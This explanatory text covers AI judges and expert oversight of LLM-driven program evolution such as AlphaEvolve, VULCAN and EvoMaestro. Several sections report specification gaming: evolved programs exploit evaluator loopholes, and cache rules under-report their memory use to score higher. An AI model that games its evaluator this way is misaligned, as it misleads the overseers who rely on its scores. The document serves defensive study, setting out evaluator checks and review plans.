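### Asking a model what is interesting

Picbreeder's users kept images because they seemed promising, and novelty search can't recognise promise. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to supply this sense of what is interesting when choosing training tasks for a learning agent. A search could choose parents in the same way.

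The program first favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing, since these were neither too easy nor too hard. The language model used a list of what the agent could already do to classify other tasks as interesting or boring. The program then multiplied the chance of practising each boring task by 0.001. In Crafter, a simplified version of the game Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones (such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood) and 1,023 impossible ones.

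| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and the model's opinion | 14 | 82 |

The agent also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it practised them less, because many were variations on the interesting ones. The model's choices worked almost as well as a list of correct answers.

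Zhang and colleagues had written those answers themselves, counting numerical repeats as boring. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can recognise repetition, and later versions added tasks that were reworded or joined together. Recognising repetition is useful, but it is much easier than seeing promise in a doughnut that will eventually lead to a skull. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a model invent tasks and then compares each new one with the most similar tasks in its archive before accepting it. This check is needed because the archive is too long for the model to consider in full when it invents a task.

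### A tournament of research ideas

The most ambitious use of AI judges so far may be Google's Co-Scientist, which evolves scientific hypotheses. The paper on it appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, according to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026). A scientist states a goal, and copies of the Gemini language model with different instructions propose hypotheses, review them, compare them in pairs and write new ones based on the winners (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2025). The system keeps the parent hypotheses, and new ones have to beat them.

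The comparisons feed an *Elo rating*, a system from chess. If A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected probability that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, and a 400-point lead means an expected 10 wins for every loss. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200. After each match, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected. The judge compares most hypotheses in a single turn, but for the top-ranked ones it writes out a debate over several turns before choosing. Gottweis and colleagues found that these debates reduced position bias.

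Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system ran longer. The system's own judge produced these ratings, so they show that it preferred the later hypotheses, not that any of the hypotheses are true. *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) uses a similar measure, in which a language model compares generated hypotheses with the abstract of a published paper. The abstract provides a fixed point of comparison, but the result still depends on a model's judgement.

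Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing which was which, for 11 goals the experts had set themselves. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5, and over 11 goals a difference that small could easily be luck. Four language models also acted as judges on 15 goals, and all of them ranked Co-Scientist first, including one whose own outputs were among those being ranked. The experts' preference was much less clear, and Gottweis and colleagues say that larger studies are needed.

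In one test, an AI judge rated the novelty of ideas that scientists had already published. Its average score was 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. A judge can't recognise a copy if it has no information about the original, and a search tool is a better remedy than a more carefully worded prompt.

The strongest evidence comes from the laboratory. Oncologists received the 30 top-ranked suggestions for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Researchers tested five of the drugs on cancer cells, and three reduced the cells' survival. When the system had to propose drugs with no earlier evidence for this disease, experts picked three for testing and one worked. These successes were only in cell cultures, and they reflect the experts' choices as well as the judge's. Researchers would have to test some low-ranked drugs to find out how much the tournament contributed.

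### What cheap judgements change

AI judges are appealing because they don't get tired, cost little, and make it possible to search for qualities that people can describe but not compute.

AI judgements are cheap enough to collect in large numbers, which helps with random mistakes but, as with pooled raters, not with systematic ones. The Nagoya researchers had set their model to answer without randomness, so asking it the same question 1,000 times would have given the same answer each time. The low cost also allows longer searches, which give selection more opportunities to exploit the errors, for the reasons given in the previous section. MADE's good results come from three rounds with four solutions each, so they are weak evidence of what would happen after the 8,000 candidates of the chair search.

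People also disagree about what is adorable, so someone has to choose whose taste the judge should follow. Picbreeder's users took the same image in different directions, whereas a single model used everywhere would favour similar things. Gottweis and colleagues mention the related risk that systems like theirs could make research directions more alike. Miyazaki and colleagues propose using several judges and telling each to answer as someone of a particular age, occupation or culture. That would add variety, but the judges' answers would still be predictions of what such people like, which only those people could confirm.

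All the judges in these experiments were much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger models will probably make fewer plain mistakes, such as misreading a chart. The improvement may be smaller on questions where people disagree, because those questions have no single right answer.

### Keeping people in the loop

A designer can start by building a *calibration set* (pairs that people have already judged) and checking how often the AI judge gives the same answers. If the judge's true rate of agreement with people is 62%, as it was for "weirdly", the designer needs about 130 pairs to have a good chance of telling it apart from guessing. At 10 seconds each, judging them takes 22 minutes. At least two people should judge each pair, to show how often people agree with one another. An AI judge that agrees with people 70% of the time is about as good as it can be if people also agree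 with one another 70% of the time, but poor if they agree 95% of the time.

The calibration set should also include candidates from late in the search. The judge in the story experiment would have looked reliable on average texts but much less reliable on the ones it rated highest. As with a preference model, the designer needs to add new pairs as the search goes on.

During the search, the computer can send uncertain cases to a person, such as draws after order-swapping and pairs on which several judges disagree. If 20% of 600 comparisons are draws, the person decides 120, which takes 20 minutes instead of the 100 needed for all 600. However, this misses cases in which the judge is confidently wrong. Having the person also check a random 5% of the remaining 480 pairs takes another four minutes and lets the designer estimate how common such cases are.

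A person can also review the judge's reasons. The Nagoya model's most common criteria for each word fit in a short table, and a reader would notice that "regularity" is an odd test of stillness. The designer could then rewrite the prompt before running the search again. The stated reasons may not be what determined the model's answers, so the designer would still need to check whether the new prompt had changed its choices.

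People can compare whole systems instead of single candidates. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes ScienceArena, a website where doctoral students and faculty vote on the outputs of competing AI research systems, and their votes produce an Elo ranking. The same approach could help a designer choose between two AI judges. The designer would run a separate search with each judge, and people would compare the results without knowing which judge had selected them.

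Finally, a person can make the last choice, as the oncologists did. In the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours reviewing the results. This is a good use of scarce time, but the judge's ranking determines which candidates the person sees, so the list should also include a few low-ranked candidates, chosen at random and unmarked.

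## Expert oversight of program evolution driven by language models

In *program evolution*, the candidates are computer programs and a language model writes the variations. A random change to a line of code usually breaks it, but a language model can read a program and make a purposeful change. The *evaluator*, code that the user normally supplies, runs each new program and returns its scores. Selection therefore depends on a computed score, as it did for the light chair. Experts write the evaluator, watch the search, and decide whether the winning program is fit to use.

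### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that several open-source projects have since imitated. The user provides a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs, and special comments mark the parts that the language model may change. The search then repeats five steps.

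1. The computer draws a parent program from an archive, along with a few other good programs for inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, the description of the problem and any advice from the user.
3. The language model replies with edits, each of which quotes a passage of the parent program and gives its replacement.
4. The computer applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the result.
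5. The new program goes into the archive with its scores.

The archive borrows from MAP-Elites and also divides the programs into partly separate populations. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the archive balances the programs' scores against variety in features such as length and complexity. A computer can measure these features easily, but an expert may care about other differences, since two programs of the same length can use completely different ideas.

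In mathematics, the evolved program often searches for the answer. Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each evolved program receives the best arrangement so far and a fixed time, perhaps 1,000 seconds, to improve it. The program's score is that of the best arrangement it finds. One slow reply from the language model can therefore start a search through millions of arrangements. Because the result is an arrangement of circles, a mathematician can check it without understanding the program that found it.

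Novikov and colleagues tested their system on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it on about 20%. One evolved program found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires.

### Tasks that need an automatic evaluator

AlphaEvolve only works on problems where a computer can score the candidates. It couldn't evolve a comfortable chair, for example, unless a computer could measure comfort. Novikov and colleagues call this requirement a limitation because it excludes tasks that need experiments by hand. The scoring can be slow, however. They consider about 100 hours of computing per program feasible, since thousands of samples from the language model can be enough.

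Qualities that are hard to define in code, such as a program's simplicity, are a partial exception. A separate language model can grade these, and the grade is either used alongside the other scores or used to reject programs that fall short. The AI judge has a smaller role here than in the previous section, but its errors can still mislead the search, for example if it grades a program as simple that engineers would not want to repair.

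Writing a good evaluator takes knowledge of the problem. In the matrix search, the evolved programs calculate with decimals and might produce a method that is only approximately correct, so the evaluator rounds each number to the nearest whole or half before checking the method. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists what the commercial version supplies: the language models, the archive and the component that builds prompts. The evaluator isn't on the list, because what it should measure depends on the customer's business.

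### What evaluators miss

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system sometimes exploited a loophole in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. One kind of loophole appears when a condition has to hold everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at certain points. For example, if a function must stay positive between 0 and 1 and the evaluator tests 1,000 evenly spaced values, a function could pass every test and still dip far below zero between those values. Testing more points narrows the untested intervals but doesn't eliminate them. It is safer to accept only functions that are constant on each of 1,000 intervals, because one test per interval then covers the whole function.

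For some problems, Georgiev and colleagues could check results without relying on the evaluator. When AlphaEvolve found a promising general construction, they asked Deep Think, another Google system, to prove a formula for its size, and compared the formula with the sizes they had already computed. In one case a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could verify line by line. AlphaProof failed on a harder version of the same problem, which also had no exact formula to compare, so the mathematicians had to check that proof by hand.

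Evaluators also contain ordinary mistakes. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025), which describes an open-source system based on the same ideas as AlphaEvolve, reports several typing errors in an evaluation function published with AlphaEvolve. The errors changed the mathematical problem, so scores from the corrected version aren't comparable with the original ones.

They also used a version of the circle problem whose evaluator tolerated overlaps of up to a millionth. Shrinking all 26 radii by a millionth removes any overlap and lowers their total by 0.000026. After this correction, their arrangement still beat AlphaEvolve's. But the totals they list for their own system and a rival, ShinkaEvolve, differ by only 0.00000025, about a hundredth of the correction, so the tolerance can decide which system holds the record when results are this close.

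#### Cache rules that hid their memory use

*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027), a computer systems conference paper, evolved rules for deciding what to discard from a full *cache*, a small, fast store of recently used data. A simulator scored each rule by how often requested data was missing from the cache. The baseline rule discarded whatever had been there longest.

A rule may store notes about each object, such as how often people have requested it. These notes take up memory, and the simulator relied on each rule to report how much. Some rules reported 16 bytes per object while using up to 40. If each object took 100 bytes, a cache of one million bytes would have room for about 7,140 objects with their notes, but the simulator would let in about 8,620. The rule would look better because it had a larger cache.

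After 50 rounds, the evaluator reported improvements of 3% to 5.1% over the baseline. Dwivedula and colleagues read the code and found that all 50 rules under-reported their memory use, which accounted for part of the gains, though they don't establish how much. They also report that the best rule improved on the baseline by 1.2% to 13.66% after manual repairs. This is hard to reconcile with the first range, because closing the loophole should have lowered the scores.

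They then used a coding agent that could explore the simulator's code before writing a rule. None of its ten rules exploited the memory reports, but several wrote to data they were only supposed to read. The second-best rule also contained a bug that released the same memory twice, which can crash a program. The bug was in a function for deleting a particular object, and the evaluator never called that function. Even a perfect score gives no information about the parts of a program that the evaluator doesn't run.

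#### Giving the language model less to write

Dwivedula and colleagues conclude that people can't be expected to review such code by hand when there are many rules to check. In their system, Vulcan, engineers write the code that manages memory and communicates with the rest of the computer. The language model writes only the code that makes the decision, such as a formula that ranks objects by how useful they are to keep. It must use a small programming language that doesn't allow direct memory handling or endless loops, so a valid program can't corrupt memory or run forever.

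The restrictions can also be too tight. In one test, the language model could only choose among eight objects that a standard rule had picked for removal. The evolved rule beat the baseline by 0.05% to 7.76%, but the standard rule alone beat it by 0.04% to 7.53%. With Vulcan's looser restrictions, the best evolved rules missed up to half as many requests as existing rules did on particular workloads.

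This approach gives an engineer a short formula to read and rules out whole classes of bugs, but it doesn't guarantee that the formula is good. A rule that can't crash may still discard the wrong objects when the pattern of requests changes.

### What experts add besides the evaluator

Experts can also improve a search through the advice they put in the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, though they didn't test this with a controlled comparison. In one example, they asked for the smallest possible Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid defined by a property involving lines. With no hints, the system left out only about q × log(q) of the q² points. They ran it again with only the hint that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible. For q = 10,000, that is roughly a million points instead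 of 92,000, ignoring constant factors. The system soon found sets that left out a constant fraction of that number, and eventually matched it.

In another part of the project, the researchers wanted programs that people could understand and that worked for problems of any size. They got better results by showing the system good solutions only for small cases. They think having less data helped it find more fundamental ideas.

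### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) studied how experts work with AlphaEvolve over three months. They gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe access to the system with a new visual interface. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems of their own choosing, and several published papers based on the results.

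All the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and some had helped to develop AlphaEvolve. Their evidence comes from interviews, messages and usage logs. It is a good source on what experts do and what goes wrong, but without a comparison group it can't show how much the interface improved the experts' results.

#### Goals that changed after the first results

The mathematicians usually ran more than one experiment on a problem. They typically started with a rough description, let an AI assistant write the starting program and evaluator, tested these briefly, and corrected whatever looked wrong. One participant's runs on a single problem grew from short trials to several days as the setup improved. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process *intentmaking*, because people work out what they want by seeing what the system does with their first attempt to describe it.

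In one exchange, a mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few planes as possible. The search had stalled because the score changed only when a program used one plane fewer, with no credit for getting close. The discussion turned to partial credit for sets of planes that missed some edges, but the mathematician worried that cutting 99% of the edges might be a very different problem from cutting them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team then suggested a high penalty for each missed edge.

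If the penalty is too small, an incomplete solution can beat a complete one. Suppose the score is the number of planes plus 0.05 for every missed edge, and lower is better. Five planes that miss ten edges score 5.5, so they beat six planes that miss none. At 0.2 per edge they score 7 and lose, but five planes that miss only one edge would still win with 5.2. A complete solution is certain to beat an incomplete one with one plane fewer only if the penalty per edge is above 1. A penalty that high brings back some of the original difficulty, because near misses score badly again. To get around this, one participant asked for a separate best score among results with no violations.

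#### Looking at results instead of code

A run could produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, so reading them was rarely practical. The mathematicians instead looked at the chart of scores, the mathematical objects the programs had constructed, and pictures of those objects. Some let a search continue after it had found a good result, to see whether it would find a simpler one. AI-written summaries of the programs were vague, but they helped people decide which ones to examine more closely.

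This is a sensible use of an expert's time when the goal is the object, but it works less well when the program itself will be used, as a cache rule would be. Experts can also miss small errors in pictures. A mathematician would notice two circles that overlapped by a tenth of their width, but not by a millionth.

#### Loopholes that got past the critic

Before a run started, a *critique agent* checked the setup. This was a language model prompted with a list of loopholes that the AlphaEvolve team had seen before. The mathematicians found it useful for spotting flaws in their evaluators, but loopholes still commonly appeared once the search was running. In one case, the system defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. Another participant said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, the system had often turned out to be cheating.

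Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many loopholes the critique agent caught or missed, and they acknowledge that evidence for their tools' effectiveness is limited. The mathematicians relied on trial runs to find loopholes the critique agent hadn't listed. They could do this freely because they had no strict limits on computing, and they ran an average of about 200 experiments each. A researcher who can run only ten would have to find more of the loopholes before launching.

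The repeated trials also created work for participants. They had trouble telling their many similar experiments apart, and the assistant sometimes damaged the rest of an evaluator when asked to change one function. Such damage is also a risk for oversight, because someone who has already checked an evaluator may not notice that a later edit has removed one of its tests.

### Steering a search while it runs

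The mathematicians mostly stopped an experiment, changed the setup and started again. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that lets an expert intervene during the run, much as people guided the maze robots described earlier. The system offers four kinds of control.

- *Suggest* lets the expert choose a parent program and describe in words how the language model should change it.
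- *Merge* combines the ideas of two programs in a new one.
- *Ban* stops a program from becoming a parent again.
- The pacing control lets the search run freely, pause between generations, or produce one program at a time.

The display shows the programs as a family tree and flags any whose score is at least 15% better than its parent's. The flags alert the expert but don't affect selection. They are useful for oversight because a sudden jump can mean either a good idea or a loophole. However, a loophole that improves the score by only a few per cent might never trigger a flag.

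EvoMaestro also recommends partners for a merge. Leaving out two small adjustments, it ranks them by

0.6 × difference from the chosen program + 0.4 × quality,

with both measures scaled from 0 to 1. A program with a quality of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 gets 0.48, while one with a quality of 0.5 and a difference of 0.9 gets 0.74. The formula therefore puts the weaker but more unusual program first, and the expert can change the weights. The system usually measures difference from the language model's explanations of its edits. Two programs can look different on this measure because the model described them differently.

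In a demonstration, one of the paper's co-authors spent about 16 hours over seven days guiding a search for a way to route traffic in a computing cluster. He noticed that the leading programs used at most 20 of their allowed 50 seconds, and suggested that the best one keep searching until just before the limit. Its score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. A later merge reached 45,000, and the final best score was 45,800. Nobody ran the same search without him, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

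#### The test with 12 participants

Liang and colleagues then asked 12 people with experience in algorithm design or optimisation to use both EvoMaestro and the web interface of ShinkaEvolve. Each participant spent 25 minutes with each system, working on a different task each time with a tree of about 50 programs. They rated both systems on scales from 1 to 7.

| Median rating | EvoMaestro | ShinkaEvolve |
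|---|---|---|
| How well the system helped them understand the search (higher is better) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Overall workload (lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.25 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Their own success at the task (lower is better) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

By their own reports, the participants clearly found EvoMaestro easier to work with, but they didn't think they had done the tasks any better with it. One task was to find programs that exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. This would have tested oversight directly, but Liang and colleagues don't report how many such programs people found with either system. They also didn't compare the quality of the final programs.

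The comparison was somewhat uneven because participants using ShinkaEvolve could only write down what they would have changed, so part of EvoMaestro's advantage may come from having controls at all. Three of the 12 participants had also taken part in the interviews that shaped EvoMaestro's design. Fifty programs are very few compared with the tens of thousands in some AlphaEvolve runs, and Liang and colleagues say that larger populations may need a different display.

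### When an AI explains the code

The highest-rated feature in Liang and colleagues' study was a chat assistant that explained programs and the differences between them. Participants gave it an average of 6.42 out of 7 for helping them understand solutions they would have struggled to grasp alone. Liang and colleagues warn that such explanations can be plausible but wrong, and that experts may miss the errors, especially outside their own field. The high rating doesn't show that the explanations were correct, because a convincing mistake can also make readers feel that they understand.

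Neither this study nor the one with the mathematicians measured how many known faults people could find in programs with and without help. The earlier experiment in which human evaluators accepted more of a trained model's wrong answers is a reason for caution.

The benefit of an assistant depends heavily on how the reviewer uses it. Suppose 20 programs each contain one serious fault, and a reviewer working alone would find 12 of them, or 60%. An assistant identifies some of the faults and describes the other programs as sound. The reviewer can confirm every correct warning and still has a 60% chance of finding each fault the assistant missed, if they look for it.

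| Share of faults the assistant finds | Found if the reviewer trusts every "sound" | Found if the reviewer checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 15.2 |
| 60% | 12 | 16.8 |
| 80% | 16 | 18.4 |

With the weakest assistant, a trusting reviewer finds fewer faults than they would have found alone. A wrong explanation can do harm even if the reviewer keeps checking. If reading that a program is sound lowers their chance of finding a fault the assistant missed from 60% to 20%, the reviewer and the weakest assistant together find only 10.4 faults. The right-hand column is probably too optimistic, because faults that are hard for the assistant to find are often hard for people too. The table also leaves out false alarms, which take time to check.

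Reviewers can protect themselves from a misleading explanation by examining the program before they read what the assistant wrote about it. They can also test the explanation. If it is that a particular step improved the program, the reviewer can remove that step and run the evaluator again. If the score doesn't fall, the explanation is probably wrong. This test is much easier for programs than for chairs, since it takes only one more run.

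An organisation that reviews many programs could measure the assistant's benefit directly by planting known faults in some of them and comparing reviews done with and without the assistant. Distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 80% takes about 80 reviews of faulty programs in each condition.

### A review plan for one run

Suppose a company wants a better cache rule. It has recordings of 30 typical workloads, plans to test 5,000 programs over three days, and can spare about two working days of an engineer's time. The times below are rough guesses, and a team with a riskier application should spend more time.

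#### Before launch: about six hours

1. The engineer writes down what the rule must improve, how much memory it may use, and which data it must not change.
2. She sets aside ten of the 30 workloads, chosen at random, and keeps them out of the search.
3. She makes the evaluator measure memory itself, so that it doesn't rely on the programs' reports, and runs each program where it can't alter the evaluator or its counters.
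4. She writes some deliberately bad programs and checks that the evaluator rejects them. One uses too much memory, one tries to change a protected counter, one returns the wrong type of answer, and one fails when asked to delete an object.
5. She asks an AI critic to look for other loopholes, then runs a trial of 100 programs and reads the best five.

The fourth step is the most valuable for the time it takes. A person can write a cheating program in a few minutes, and each one that gets a good score reveals a flaw in the scoring before the search can build on it.

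#### During the search: about three hours

The engineer looks at the scores twice a day. She reads programs that improve on their parents by more than 15%, along with a few random ones in case a loophole brings only small gains. If 1% of the 5,000 programs improve that much, she has 50 to read, which takes two and a half hours at three minutes each.

When the expert finds a loophole, she pauses the search and repairs the evaluator. Banning only the program that exploited the loophole could leave related programs that use the same trick, so the computer has to score the whole archive again with the repaired evaluator. If most of the high-scoring programs depend on the loophole, it is better to restart from an earlier version of the archive.

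#### Before use: about six hours

She chooses one program and tests it once on the ten reserved workloads. If it reduced misses by 12% in the search but by only 4% on the reserved workloads, 4% is the better estimate of what the company will gain. Trying several finalists and keeping the best would make this check less independent, as with the reserved raters described earlier.

Next, she runs the functions that the evaluator never called and checks for memory errors with a standard tool. A colleague who did not help write the evaluator reads the program, writes a short account of how it works, and only then compares that account with the AI's explanation. They test any disagreement by changing the code and running it again.

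If the program passes, the company first runs it on 1% of its machines, which it sets to switch back to the old rule automatically if misses or crashes increase. This is the first test on live requests, which may differ from all 30 recordings.

The colleague may also find that nobody can follow the program well enough to repair it. In that case, the archive may contain a simpler alternative. A ten-line rule that reduces misses by 3% could be a better choice than a 900-line one that reduces them by 4%, and the engineers who will maintain the chosen rule are the right people to decide.
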